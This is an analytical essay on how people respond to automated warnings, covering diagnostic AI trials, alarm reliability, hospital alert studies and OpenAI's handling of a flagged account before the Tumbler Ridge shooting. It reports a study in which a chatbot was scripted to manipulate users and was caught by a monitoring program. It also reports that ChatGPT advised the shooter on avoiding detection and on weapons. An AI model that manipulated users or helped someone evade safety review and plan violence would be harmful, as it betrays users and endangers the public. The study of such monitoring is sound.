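*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 voice consultations between thirteen Spanish family doctors and simulated patients, some with an assistant that displayed possible diagnoses as they talked and some without. When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases. In the other consultations, the assistant generated suggestions that the doctors never saw, and when those were wrong, the doctors still gave the same wrong diagnosis in 38.8% of cases. So a good part of the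 apparent following is doctors and the assistant making the same mistake independently. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, the study was small, and one author works at the company that makes the assistant. Doctors with the assistant were also more accurate overall, with the right diagnosis among their three best guesses 74.6% of the time, against 62.3% without it.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each, with GPT-4's advice in one of three formats or none at all. They counted a radiologist as following the model whenever their diagnoses matched, so the figures may include radiologists who would have reached the same diagnosis without it. When GPT-4 gave a single wrong diagnosis with little or no explanation, 25% to 31% of radiologists'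 answers matched it. With step-by-step reasoning, 30% did. With a ranked list of five possibilities, 63% to 80% matched the wrong diagnosis at the top. Yet doctors learn to work from ranked lists because considering alternatives should stop them settling too early on one answer.

The comparison between formats is less reliable than the sample size suggests. GPT-4 was wrong on five of the 20 cases in the single-answer format, seven in the ranked list and four in the step-by-step format. The mistakes were not all on the same cases, and some may have been easier to spot. Still, radiologists rejected most of the wrong answers in the single-answer format, which is better than expected from the mammogram experiment. Step-by-step reasoning also raised their accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone. In the Ohio State study, explanations had almost no effect, perhaps because a note about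 a laboratory value beside a red bar is easier to ignore than an argument that leads to the diagnosis.

Telling doctors when to doubt the model also seems to help. In the randomised trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training received ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, three of which contained planted serious errors. Some doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light can only help where the other models do not share the error.

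Nearly all of these results come from simulated or written cases in which the researchers chose or knew the errors. There is less evidence from ordinary practice, but it is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment with the notes of doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the notes apart, and the doctors' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

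### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

In its report *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, blames automation bias for harms ranging from false accusations to deaths. An incident at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, in October 2025 seems at first to be another example. The school system uses software called Omnilert to check footage from more than 7,000 cameras for objects that look like guns. One evening it flagged a bag of crisps. The student who had been holding the bag told The Baltimore Banner that police officers pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him.

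East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student's Bag of Chips for Gun* reproduces a joint statement by the schools and the police that gives a timeline. Omnilert sent the alert at 7:04 p.m. Two school safety officials and a safe-schools facilitator who worked with the police department reviewed it and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because school hours were over. The first police officer arrived at 7:23 in response to "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon".

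Within two minutes, the reviewers had looked at the picture, disagreed with the machine and overridden it, which critics of automation say people fail to do. The principal did not know that they had cancelled the alert, as a school spokesperson acknowledged in Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School*. The system notified staff like the principal only for their awareness, and it sent them cancellations too. By the time officers reached the school, the doubtful camera match was being treated as a person with a weapon.

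If anyone showed automation bias, it was the principal, who acted on an alert without finding out what the reviewers had decided. But even that is uncertain, because a principal who believes there may be a gun at the school has good reason to report it at once. The officers were responding to people and had no obvious reason to treat the report as a computer's guess. The school system responded to the event as a breakdown in communication, with reminders in its annual safety training and an instruction to take concerns directly to senior safety or school officials. The superintendent defended the software afterwards.

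### Following the advice one already agrees with

Another objection is that people accept advice that fits what they already believe and set the rest aside, rather than deferring to algorithms as such. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) calls this selective adherence and tests it alongside automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more closely than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whichever source it came from.

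In the third experiment, civil servants showed no preference for advice that matched stereotypes. The experiment took place soon after a national scandal over the authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more cautious. The evidence for selective adherence among officials is therefore weaker than the idea's popularity suggests.

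Their result on automation bias also answers a different question from the one the cockpit researchers asked. It concerns whether a warning gains or loses weight because it comes from a machine, whereas Mosier and colleagues wanted to know whether people with an aid stop checking for themselves. People could stop checking just as much with a human adviser as with a machine, and an experiment that compares the two would then find no difference.

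If selective adherence is real, it would still be a problem for hazard warnings. Most people responsible for a system already believe that it is safe, so they would accept the absence of a warning and question an alarm that contradicts their belief.

### How people can both dismiss and defer

Automation bias and high override rates can both occur because they tend to appear under different conditions. One difference is when the advice arrives. A medication alert interrupts a doctor who has already chosen a drug, so heeding it means reversing that decision. Participants in the Ohio State study saw the prediction while they were still deciding, and it gave them the number they had to estimate.

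A 2026 trial of a language model in primary care, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, suggests that timing can matter even when the advice is good. The model raised a red alert when it classified what the clinician had documented as wrong or harmful. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with these alerts and rated 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the 1,000 in full, 57.3% in part, and 23.2% not at all. The panel judged 71.6% of these decisions unjustified. At least 484 of those 716 decisions came from clinicians who had followed the advice to some extent, so the common fault was following only part of it. Doctors who readily accept a model's diagnosis can thus be slow to accept its corrections.

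A system's record also affects whether people follow it. The mammogram experiment began with ten correct suggestions, and Skitka and colleagues gave their students an aid that was nearly always right, whereas most medication alerts are useless to the doctor who receives them. Effort may matter as much, although no experiment described here isolates it. Clicking past an alert is quicker than rewriting a prescription, accepting a suggested diagnosis is quicker than working one out, and doing nothing when a system gives no warning takes no time. If people under pressure take the quickest option, the same person will override alerts, accept suggestions and miss unflagged hazards in one shift. The findings on workload fit this account. Parasuraman and Manzey associate heavy workload with complacency, and Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians accepted fewer reminders as the number per visit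 rose.

Some of the contrast also comes from what researchers measure. In experiments on automation bias, researchers plant errors in 30% to 50% of the advice and count how many people follow the wrong advice. This shows that people can be misled, but not how often it happens at work. Override rates leave out clinicians who missed a hazard because they relied on the system to flag it. To count those errors, a hospital would have to examine a sample of patients for whom no alert fired.

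## The case that people respond to how reliable a warning is

A third answer is that people dismiss or defer to warnings according to the warning system's record. On this view, doctors override drug alerts because most of those they have seen were useless, and radiologists accept a suggestion because the last ten were right. If so, a hospital or a company can change how people respond by changing how often its warnings prove true. Laboratory experiments support this view well. The evidence from tornado warnings, air traffic control and hospital trials is more mixed, partly because researchers outside the laboratory can rarely vary a warning's reliability while keeping everything else the same.

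### The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect occurs when earlier false warnings make people respond less to true ones. Alert fatigue is broader because it can also come from the number of warnings. Hospital staff who received 200 true warnings a day might tire of them, but they would not have learned to disbelieve them.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) tested whether, and how much, the reliability of alarms affects people's responses to them. They gave 138 undergraduates a demanding hand-eye task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. The alarms had three levels of urgency, marked by colour and by sounds from civilian cockpits. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true, a pattern called probability matching. The other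 10% or so used an all-or-none strategy.

This is good evidence that people notice reliability and adjust to it, but weaker evidence that they adjust well. Suppose that a share *r* of alarms is true, and that people have no other way to tell true alarms from false ones. Someone who responds to a share *r* of them, in effect at random, handles *r*² + (1 − *r*)² of the alarms correctly, by responding to true ones and ignoring false ones. Someone who responds to every alarm when most are true, and to none when most are false, does at least as well at every level of reliability.

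| Share of alarms that are true | True alarms ignored under matching | Alarms handled correctly under matching | Alarms handled correctly under all-or-none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 62.5% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 75% | 62.5% | 75% |
| 2% | 98% | 96% | 98% |

The bottom row extends the pattern to the detector described earlier, whose warnings are true 2% of the time, a rate well below any that Bliss and colleagues tested. A person who acted on warnings only as often as they are true would ignore 98% of the real hazards it caught. That may be harmless for a small hazard, but it would be disastrous for the $10 billion one, where every warning is worth acting on. So people can respond sensibly to how reliable a warning is without taking proper account of what is at stake.

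If people match their response rate to the share of alarms that are true, a more sensitive detector can protect them less. For example, engineers might choose between two detector settings. The sensitive setting catches 90% of hazards, but only a quarter of its alarms are true. The strict setting catches 60%, and three-quarters of its alarms are true. People who acted on every alarm would be better protected by the sensitive setting. People who match would act on 22.5% of hazards with the sensitive setting (0.9 × 0.25) and 45% with the strict one (0.6 × 0.75). Developers who tested the detector without testing how people respond to it would choose the less protective setting.

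Unlike most people who receive warnings at work, the students had no stake in the alarms and no way to investigate them. The student pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's experiments also complied less when false alarms increased, but they too were in a simulation. The field evidence comes mainly from two places where forecasters and engineers have kept long records of which warnings were false.

### Tornado warnings

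The US National Weather Service classed 75% of the tornado warnings it issued in 2008 as false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) noted that theory and intuition both predict that false alarms weaken people's response to warnings, yet researchers had found little evidence of this. The false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings with no tornado, varies across the country, so they used a regression model of casualties from 1986 onwards to test whether comparable tornadoes killed or injured more people where warnings had more often been false.

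A one-standard-deviation rise in the local false-alarm ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more tornado deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (2017) reported that American forecasters had since adopted a higher threshold for issuing a warning, like the strict detector above, so they missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit despite those risks.

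Simmons and Sutter counted casualties but did not observe how people responded to warnings. Places with many false alarms may differ from others in ways that a regression does not account for, such as how their storms form or how quickly help arrives. Surveys of residents have given mixed results. People define a false alarm in widely different ways. The true false alarm rate in their county predicts whether they act on a warning, but not what they believe the rate is. People may learn from experience without being able to estimate the rate, or the rate may be correlated with something else that affects their response.

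### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers have an alarm that sounds when two aircraft are on course to come too close together. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined the radar tracks surrounding 497 of these alerts at five American facilities. For each alert they recorded whether it was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, how long the controller took to respond, and whether the aircraft came too close.

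Of the alerts, 47% were false. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to leave them unanswered. These facilities also had no more cases of aircraft coming too close. "Cry-wolf appeared to be absent," they wrote, meaning that controllers did not seem to have learned to disbelieve the alerts. This is the best field evidence against the idea that false alarms always weaken the response to true ones.

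Wickens and colleagues also found that controllers often acted before the alert sounded. A controller who has already seen two aircraft converging on the radar doesn't need to believe the alert, so its record can have little effect on what the controller does. Tornado warnings differ because most people who hear one cannot see the tornado. The two findings are compatible if false alarms do the most damage when people have no other way to check the warning. Neither study tested that explanation directly.

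The 47% figure is also fairly low for an alarm. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts at en-route facilities were nuisances, along with 91% of the alerts there that warn of an aircraft flying too low. They based the estimate partly on how often and how quickly controllers responded, so it could count a true alert that a controller ignored as a nuisance. This makes it a poor basis for studying the cry-wolf effect. Rates can be far higher than either American estimate. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from a West African control system over 11 months and judged 313 of them false, a rate that gives controllers almost no reason to respond.

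### Sepsis alerts before the randomised trials

In 2021 Wong and colleagues, writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, tested a machine-learned sepsis score built into the hospital record software of Epic, a large American supplier. Across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, the score missed two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis, although it flagged 18% of all patients. Only about 12% of its alerts were true. Epic has since revised the model. The study measured accuracy, not doctors' reactions, but if people respond to how reliable a warning is, doctors would have had good reason to ignore that version.

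A year later, Adams and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* on a different sepsis system, TREWS, at five American hospitals. Among flagged patients who had sepsis, those whose clinician confirmed the alert within three hours were about 19% less likely to die in hospital than those whose clinician did not, after adjustment for other differences. In a companion paper, the same group reported that clinicians had evaluated 89% of the alerts, a far higher rate than for most drug alerts.

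These results made it plausible that clinicians will engage with a better warning. But nobody had assigned patients at random to a quick or a slow response. A clinician may confirm an alert quickly because the ward is quiet, and a quiet ward may itself help patients survive. The results also compare only quick and slow responses to an alert, so they cannot show how those patients would have fared without one.

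### What randomised trials of hospital warnings found

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients' doctors see the warnings, so a difference in deaths is easier to credit to the warnings. A warning might save lives because it is accurate. It might also do so because it reaches someone who would not otherwise have known, or because the hospital has assigned staff to respond to it, and neither of these has much to do with reliability.

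The clearest success for an alert sent to a doctor involves electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a 2024 trial with 15,965 patients treated by 39 physicians. An AI system read each patient's electrocardiogram and estimated the risk of death. In the intervention group, the patient's physician received a report and a warning message if the risk was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of that group had died, compared with 4.3% of the control group. The reduction was mainly among patients with high-risk readings, whose death rate was 31% lower than in the control group (95% confidence interval 10% to 47%).

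The improvement was concentrated among flagged patients, as one would expect if the warnings caused it, because only their doctors had new information to act on. Lin and colleagues report in *Nature Medicine* that flagged patients in the intervention group also received more intensive care than similar patients in the control group. The accuracy of the reading mattered, and so did sending the warning to a doctor who was already in charge of the patient and could order treatment without asking anyone.

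A similar system led to more diagnoses in another trial, but not to fewer deaths. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports a trial in which an AI system screened hospital inpatients' electrocardiograms for a weakly pumping heart. Doctors newly diagnosed the condition in about 1.5% of the intervention group and 1.1% of the control group. They ordered echocardiograms, the ultrasound scans that usually follow a positive reading, for 17.1% of the intervention group and 17.3% of the control group, and 4.3% and 4.5% of patients died. Neither rate differed significantly, even among patients the system rated high risk. With no increase in scans and only about one extra diagnosis for every 250 patients, there was little reason to expect a measurable fall in deaths.

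Following up on unheeded warnings may help. In EAGLE, a trial of AI screening for the same heart condition with 22,641 patients at 45 Mayo Clinic practices, clinicians received an email when a result was positive. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* reports that clinicians who neither ordered an echocardiogram nor gave a reason for declining received another email. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, a review that includes this trial, concludes that AI readings of electrocardiograms improved the detection of such conditions, with modest improvements in outcomes such as mortality. However, the inpatient trial also raised detection, and hospital patients may get an echocardiogram anyway, so comparing the two trials does not show whether the second email made a difference.

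### A warning built from nurses' own concern

The largest reported fall in deaths comes from the CONCERN early warning system. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check more often and write more notes than the rules require, and the system's machine-learning model looks for those patterns in the records rather than relying on abnormal vital signs in the usual way. Every hour it rates the patient's risk of deteriorating as green, yellow or red.

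Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomly assigned 74 units in four American hospitals to show the ratings or not. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays, and *Nature Medicine* published it in 2025. On units with the system, every nurse and prescriber on the team saw the coloured icon in the patient list when they logged in. It didn't interrupt them, and they could open it to see the details of the prediction. The hospitals kept the same rules for escalating care on all units.

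Patients on units with the system had a 36% lower adjusted risk of death (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%). NEJM Journal Watch gives the unadjusted death rates as 0.55% and 0.95%, which would mean one fewer death per 250 patients. The adjusted figure is the better estimate because the comparison group included 12 intensive care units and the intervention group only nine. Patients on units with the system were also 25% more likely to make an unplanned move to intensive care, which suggests that teams acted on the ratings.

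Other details of the result also call for some caution. The analysis counts a death only if it was the first serious event recorded, so it leaves out patients who moved to intensive care and died there. On the raw counts, units with the system had about two more unplanned transfers and four fewer deaths per 1,000 stays. Even if every extra transfer had ended in an uncounted death, roughly half of the gap in deaths would remain. The preprint also reported that stays were 11.2% shorter on average, but a correction has since reduced that to about 4%, according to Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*.

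Accuracy alone probably doesn't explain the benefit. The nurses already had much of the information, and the model passed it to people who could order treatment. Rossetti, in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, described the system as "making nurses' expert instincts visible to the entire care team". The hospitals had assigned no extra staff to respond, which counts against the idea that a warning works only with a dedicated team behind it. The ratings were based on a colleague's judgement, which a doctor may find easier to believe than a score from blood tests.

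### Sending the alert to a response team

Hospitals have also tried the opposite, sending alerts straight to staff whose job is to respond. In *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, the rapid response team at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis received alerts about some patients on eight medical units, while alerts about other patients stayed hidden. Of the 571 patients, 17.8% of those with visible alerts went to intensive care, compared with 18.2% of those whose alerts were hidden. The trial was small, and intensive care transfers are an awkward measure, since an alert might prevent some and prompt others. Still, the result suggests that a validated algorithm and a designated recipient are not enough by themselves.

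Some hospitals introduce an alert and a response to it together, which makes their effects hard to separate. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a Canadian study of CHARTwatch, a system that predicts deterioration on general medical wards. The hospital linked the alerts to a care pathway for high-risk patients, and nurses used the risk information to decide whom to watch and how to share out patients. The researchers compared 13,649 admissions with the period before the system and with 8,470 admissions to other wards that had no alerts. Any improvement would be an effect of the alerts and pathway together, so a hospital that used the algorithm without the pathway could not count on the same result.

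Yin and colleagues pooled the randomised evidence up to 2026 and found no clear benefit from predictive models as a class. They included 28 trials of systems that monitor patients for deterioration outside intensive care, but only six contributed to the main estimate of deaths. Compared with standard care, the odds ratio for death was 1.22 for predictive models (95% credible interval 0.61 to 2.31), 0.91 for systems that apply fixed rules (0.35 to 2.30) and 0.70 for continuous monitoring of vital signs (0.36 to 1.29). Each interval includes both a large benefit and serious harm, and the reviewers rated their confidence in all the comparisons as very low.

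The figure for predictive models also has a flaw. One of the trials behind it, CoMET, displayed patients' predicted risk at some beds but not others, and clinicians tended to move the patients they thought sicker into the beds with the display. Those moves probably made the display look worse than it was, and they show that the clinicians wanted it. The estimate leaves out CONCERN, whose results covered intensive care units too.

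The trials give limited support to the claim that people respond to how reliable a warning is. Some show that clinicians act on warnings from machine-learning models and that patients can benefit. None compared a more accurate warning with a less accurate one while keeping the recipient and the response the same. Yin and colleagues also found no trial that directly compared the different classes of system. They point out that an accurate model can fail because it changes no decision, because nobody is clearly responsible for acting, or because clinicians already have the information it provides.

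### A warning at the moment of decision

The timing of a warning may matter as much as its accuracy. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested this with warnings from one AI system about another's behaviour. They asked 150 Americans to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with the help of a chatbot. They had instructed the chatbot to manipulate the user at ten set points in the two conversations. It might flatter the user, push one hotel over another, claim to have feelings, slip in an unrequested topic, or encourage something unsafe.

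The study had five groups of 30 participants. One group had no protection, and two received a briefing on manipulative tactics beforehand, one of them with a writing exercise. For the other two, a program monitored each message. When it detected manipulation, an animated dog beside the chat barked and asked the user to think again. One of these groups could dismiss the warning immediately, while the other had to type a reply, which could be anything, before continuing.

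| Group | Manipulative recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| No protection | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise beforehand | 59.3% |
| Warning during the chat, dismissable | 53.7% |
| Warning during the chat, written reply required | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning differed significantly from no protection. In one choice between two real hotels, the chatbot favoured the one with the higher price and lower rating. Half of the unprotected group chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those given dismissable warnings.

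The researchers had predicted that the required reply would give the strongest protection, because studies of single decisions had found that making people stop and think reduces their reliance on AI advice. Instead, it seemed to weaken the effect. But the 63.0% figure did not differ significantly from either the 53.7% or the 71.7%, so the experiment shows only that the reply had no detectable benefit. With 30 people in each group, it could detect only fairly large differences.

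Participants rarely seemed to notice the manipulation, even when they resisted it. They could flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80% never did. The dismissable warning changed their choices but did not make them more likely to flag messages or to report afterwards that they had seen manipulation. Decision-makers can apparently heed a warning without being able to say what the hazard was.

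The monitoring program was far more reliable than most medical alerts. Participants who could dismiss the warnings received on average about 8.7 correct alerts and 4.1 false ones, judged against the researchers' script, so about two in three were correct. This fits the view that people respond to reliability but doesn't test it, because the researchers did not vary the share of false alerts. They also counted only the manipulative recommendations, so the figures don't show whether false alerts also discouraged people from following good advice. Participants had nothing real at stake, since they didn't go to Paris or pay for the hotel.

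### Whether published trials are typical

One objection to the reliability view is that the trials describe successful deployments. A hospital that agrees to a trial usually has enthusiastic staff, a team that has adapted the system to its records, and researchers who want it to work. CONCERN's developers ran its trial themselves. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for a large trial of a system that predicts cardiac arrest, and several of its authors work for VUNO, a South Korean medical AI company. If developers publish only their successes, the literature will make clinicians look more responsive than they are.

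The published record, however, includes disappointing results. The Barnes-Jewish trial found almost no difference in intensive care transfers, the electrocardiogram trial among hospital inpatients found more cases of weak hearts but no significant difference in deaths, and the pooled estimate for predictive models leans slightly towards harm. Publishing a protocol in advance, as Kim and colleagues did, also makes a disappointing result harder to hide. Yin and colleagues searched trial registries for missing results but could neither confirm nor exclude publication bias. Of the nine trials that best fitted their criteria, they rated only one as having a low risk of bias.

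The objection is stronger for systems that nobody has tested in a trial. Hospitals were already using Epic's sepsis score widely when Wong and colleagues found that about seven in eight of its alerts were false. If clinicians respond to reliability, they will ignore a system like that. The reliability view therefore predicts much the same behaviour in ordinary hospitals as the dismissal view, until someone measures how often the local warnings are true.

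## The case that the obstacle is the organisation that must act

The first three answers concern one person facing one warning: a doctor who tires of alerts, trusts a suggestion too easily, or learns how often the alarm is right. In many organisations, though, an analyst or on-call engineer reads the warning and can only pass on a view to someone else, who decides whether to act. According to the fourth answer, serious warnings fail at this stage. The staff who read them believe them, but the warnings never reach anyone with authority, or the people with authority apply a stricter test or have more to lose by acting.

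If the organisation is the obstacle, a more accurate detector will not help much. Neither will training staff to take alerts seriously, because they already do. The organisation would have to change who hears a warning and who may act on it. Some evidence from hospitals and schools fits this account. The CONCERN ratings carried nurses' worries to doctors who could order treatment, and at Kenwood High School the principal did not know that the reviewers had cancelled the alert.

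### The gap between warning and response

Researchers who study how to prevent wars use the term "warning-response gap" for cases in which diplomats, aid workers and journalists report that violence is coming and governments do little. Rwanda is the best-known case. On 11 January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers there, cabled headquarters in New York about an informant who had described hidden weapons and an order to register all the Tutsi in Kigali, the capital. The informant suspected that the purpose was to exterminate them. Dallaire planned to seize the weapons, but headquarters replied that a raid went beyond his mandate and told him to take the information to Rwanda's president. The genocide began in April and killed hundreds of thousands of people.

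*Warning about War* (2019), by Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto, challenges the usual explanation for such failures, that leaders lacked the political will to act. It treats a warning as an attempt to persuade, and examines what leads a recipient to listen, believe and act. In its account, the outcome depends on the kind of conflict, the political circumstances, and the relationship between the person giving the warning and the person receiving it. Dallaire's cable shows why the warning deserves as much scrutiny as the recipient. The message that officials in New York read proposed a dangerous operation, and in it Dallaire expressed reservations about the informant's sudden change of heart and did not rule out a trap.

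Two parts of this approach also apply to automated warnings. First, people judge the action a warning calls for as well as the hazard, so they need more convincing before a drastic step than before a minor precaution, as the cost-loss rule also implies. Second, the relationship between source and recipient matters, and software usually has none with a company's leaders. An employee has to vouch for the warning and take it to someone who can decide, so the response depends on that employee's standing and persistence as well as on the evidence.

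### A flagged ChatGPT account in Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated review system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had described scenarios of gun violence to the chatbot. About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, and some urged the company to do so, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the authorities.

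After the shooting, the company explained its decision, according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. It said that it refers a user to the police when there is an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that it had found no credible or imminent planning.

OpenAI responded to the flag with a ban that protected its service but not the people around the user. The ban also failed to keep her off ChatGPT. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), which draws on her chat history, reports that she quickly moved to a second account, where the chatbot advised her on how to avoid another flag. Over the following months she discussed homemade weapons with it and imagined mass shootings. OpenAI says it discovered the second account only after the attack. The employees who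 were worried in June therefore had nothing new to take to their managers, even though evidence was accumulating on the company's servers.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old brother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five pupils and an educational assistant before killing herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after learning of the shooting. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police earlier.

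The software raised the warning, people read it, and some of them believed it. But the organisation did not refer the case to the police, the only ones who could have visited the home or looked for weapons.

OpenAI's rule, which requires a threat to be both credible and imminent, may explain part of the failure even if everyone applied it honestly. The attack came eight months after the June flag, so it was not imminent then, and much of the preparation may not have started. In October 2026 the FBI arrested James Cody Bryant, a Washington State resident whom prosecutors accuse of giving Van Rootselaar advice and money in the six months before the shooting. Bryant has pleaded not guilty. If the prosecutors are right, the conspiracy began after the only time OpenAI is known to have considered calling the police. The rule gives staff no way to refer a threat that is credible but slow to develop,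 and closing the account left them without a natural moment to reconsider.

Nobody can say whether a call from OpenAI would have saved the victims. The police had already visited the household several times over mental health concerns. Those visits did not prevent the attack, which could mean a call was less likely to have helped. But an officer who also knew about the conversations OpenAI had seen might have treated the next visit differently.

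### Who decided not to call

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, describes 30 more complaints that pupils, teachers and others present at the school filed on 2 September. The plaintiffs say OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team read the flagged conversations, concluded that they "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended alerting the Canadian police. The September plaintiffs also say the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled the investigators.

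One plaintiff, a teacher, alleges that Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, or someone under him made the decision, and that Altman ratified it. She alleges this "on information and belief", a legal phrase for a claim that a plaintiff has reason to think true but cannot yet prove. The plaintiffs have not named Lehane as a defendant.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that neither politics nor public relations played any part. In the statements to NPR that Bond quotes, he does not say who made the decision.

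If the plaintiffs are right, trained investigators believed the warning and executives with other priorities overruled them, which would fit the organisational view exactly. If Kwon is right, the people responsible for such cases applied a standard to a difficult case and reached a decision that some of their colleagues disputed. That would still be an organisational decision, but the failure would lie in the standard or in the judgement of how credible the threat was.

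The two sides also describe the flag differently. OpenAI says its systems identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities". The plaintiffs say the label was "gun violence activity and attack planning" (Claims Journal, 2026). If the plaintiffs' wording is accurate, the software had classed the conversations as attack planning, and the human reviewers decided that the planning was neither credible nor imminent.

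British Columbia's government and the local school district also sued. In the complaint, quoted in Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*, their lawyers claim that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the attack. By November there were 41 suits, and OpenAI and Altman asked the court to dismiss them all. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026), their lawyers argued that the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech, protects conversations with chatbots, and that the company had no duty to alert the police. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that they also argued the court should not hold OpenAI to the standard of psychotherapists, who must warn the authorities of a patient's credible threats.

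The defence lawyers also say that none of the more than 10,000 messages in the account named the school, and that daily use fell from about 30 messages between January and October 2025 to about three from November. Without a named target, an investigator has less to give the police. But Mother Jones reports that Van Rootselaar discussed schools and shopping malls as possible locations, so the messages may have indicated the kind of target. The fall in use is poor evidence that the danger had fallen, since she attacked about three months after it began.

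Outsiders cannot yet check whether the conversations of June 2025 met OpenAI's own test. The company has asked the court to keep the full chat history sealed, arguing that its release could harm the Canadian police investigation. The province and the school district replied that sealing it would hide more than 4,000 pages. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also contesting an order from the provincial privacy commissioner to hand over documents about its policies and the shooter's conversations.

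Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and now helps run a non-profit that studies AI risks, sees a problem that would exist whoever made this decision. He told NPR that only people who make money from the technology examine these safety systems. A company that refers a user to the police risks a privacy complaint and perhaps bad publicity. If it stays silent and nothing happens, nobody outside the company learns that the user was flagged.

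### The flags that led to nothing

Readers now know which account mattered, but the staff who debated it in June 2025 did not. Most people who write about violence to a chatbot are not planning any. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a post on its referral policy, explains that they may be asking about the news, expressing fear or anger, or discussing violence in fiction, history or politics. The company has also cited its users' privacy, as Futurism notes. A false report can also be dangerous, as the incident at Kenwood High School showed.

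The weight of these reasons depends on how many other accounts looked as alarming as this one. Neither OpenAI's statements in the press coverage nor the complaints quoted there include that number. The cost-loss rule shows why it matters. Suppose that exactly one of the accounts that alarm reviewers this much belongs to a person who will kill eight people, that a police visit would prevent the attack half the time, and that each life is valued at $10 million. Referring every such account to the police would then avert an expected loss of $40 million. The policy would do more good than harm only if the average cost of a referral, counting police time and harm to innocent users, were less than $40 million divided by the number of referrals.

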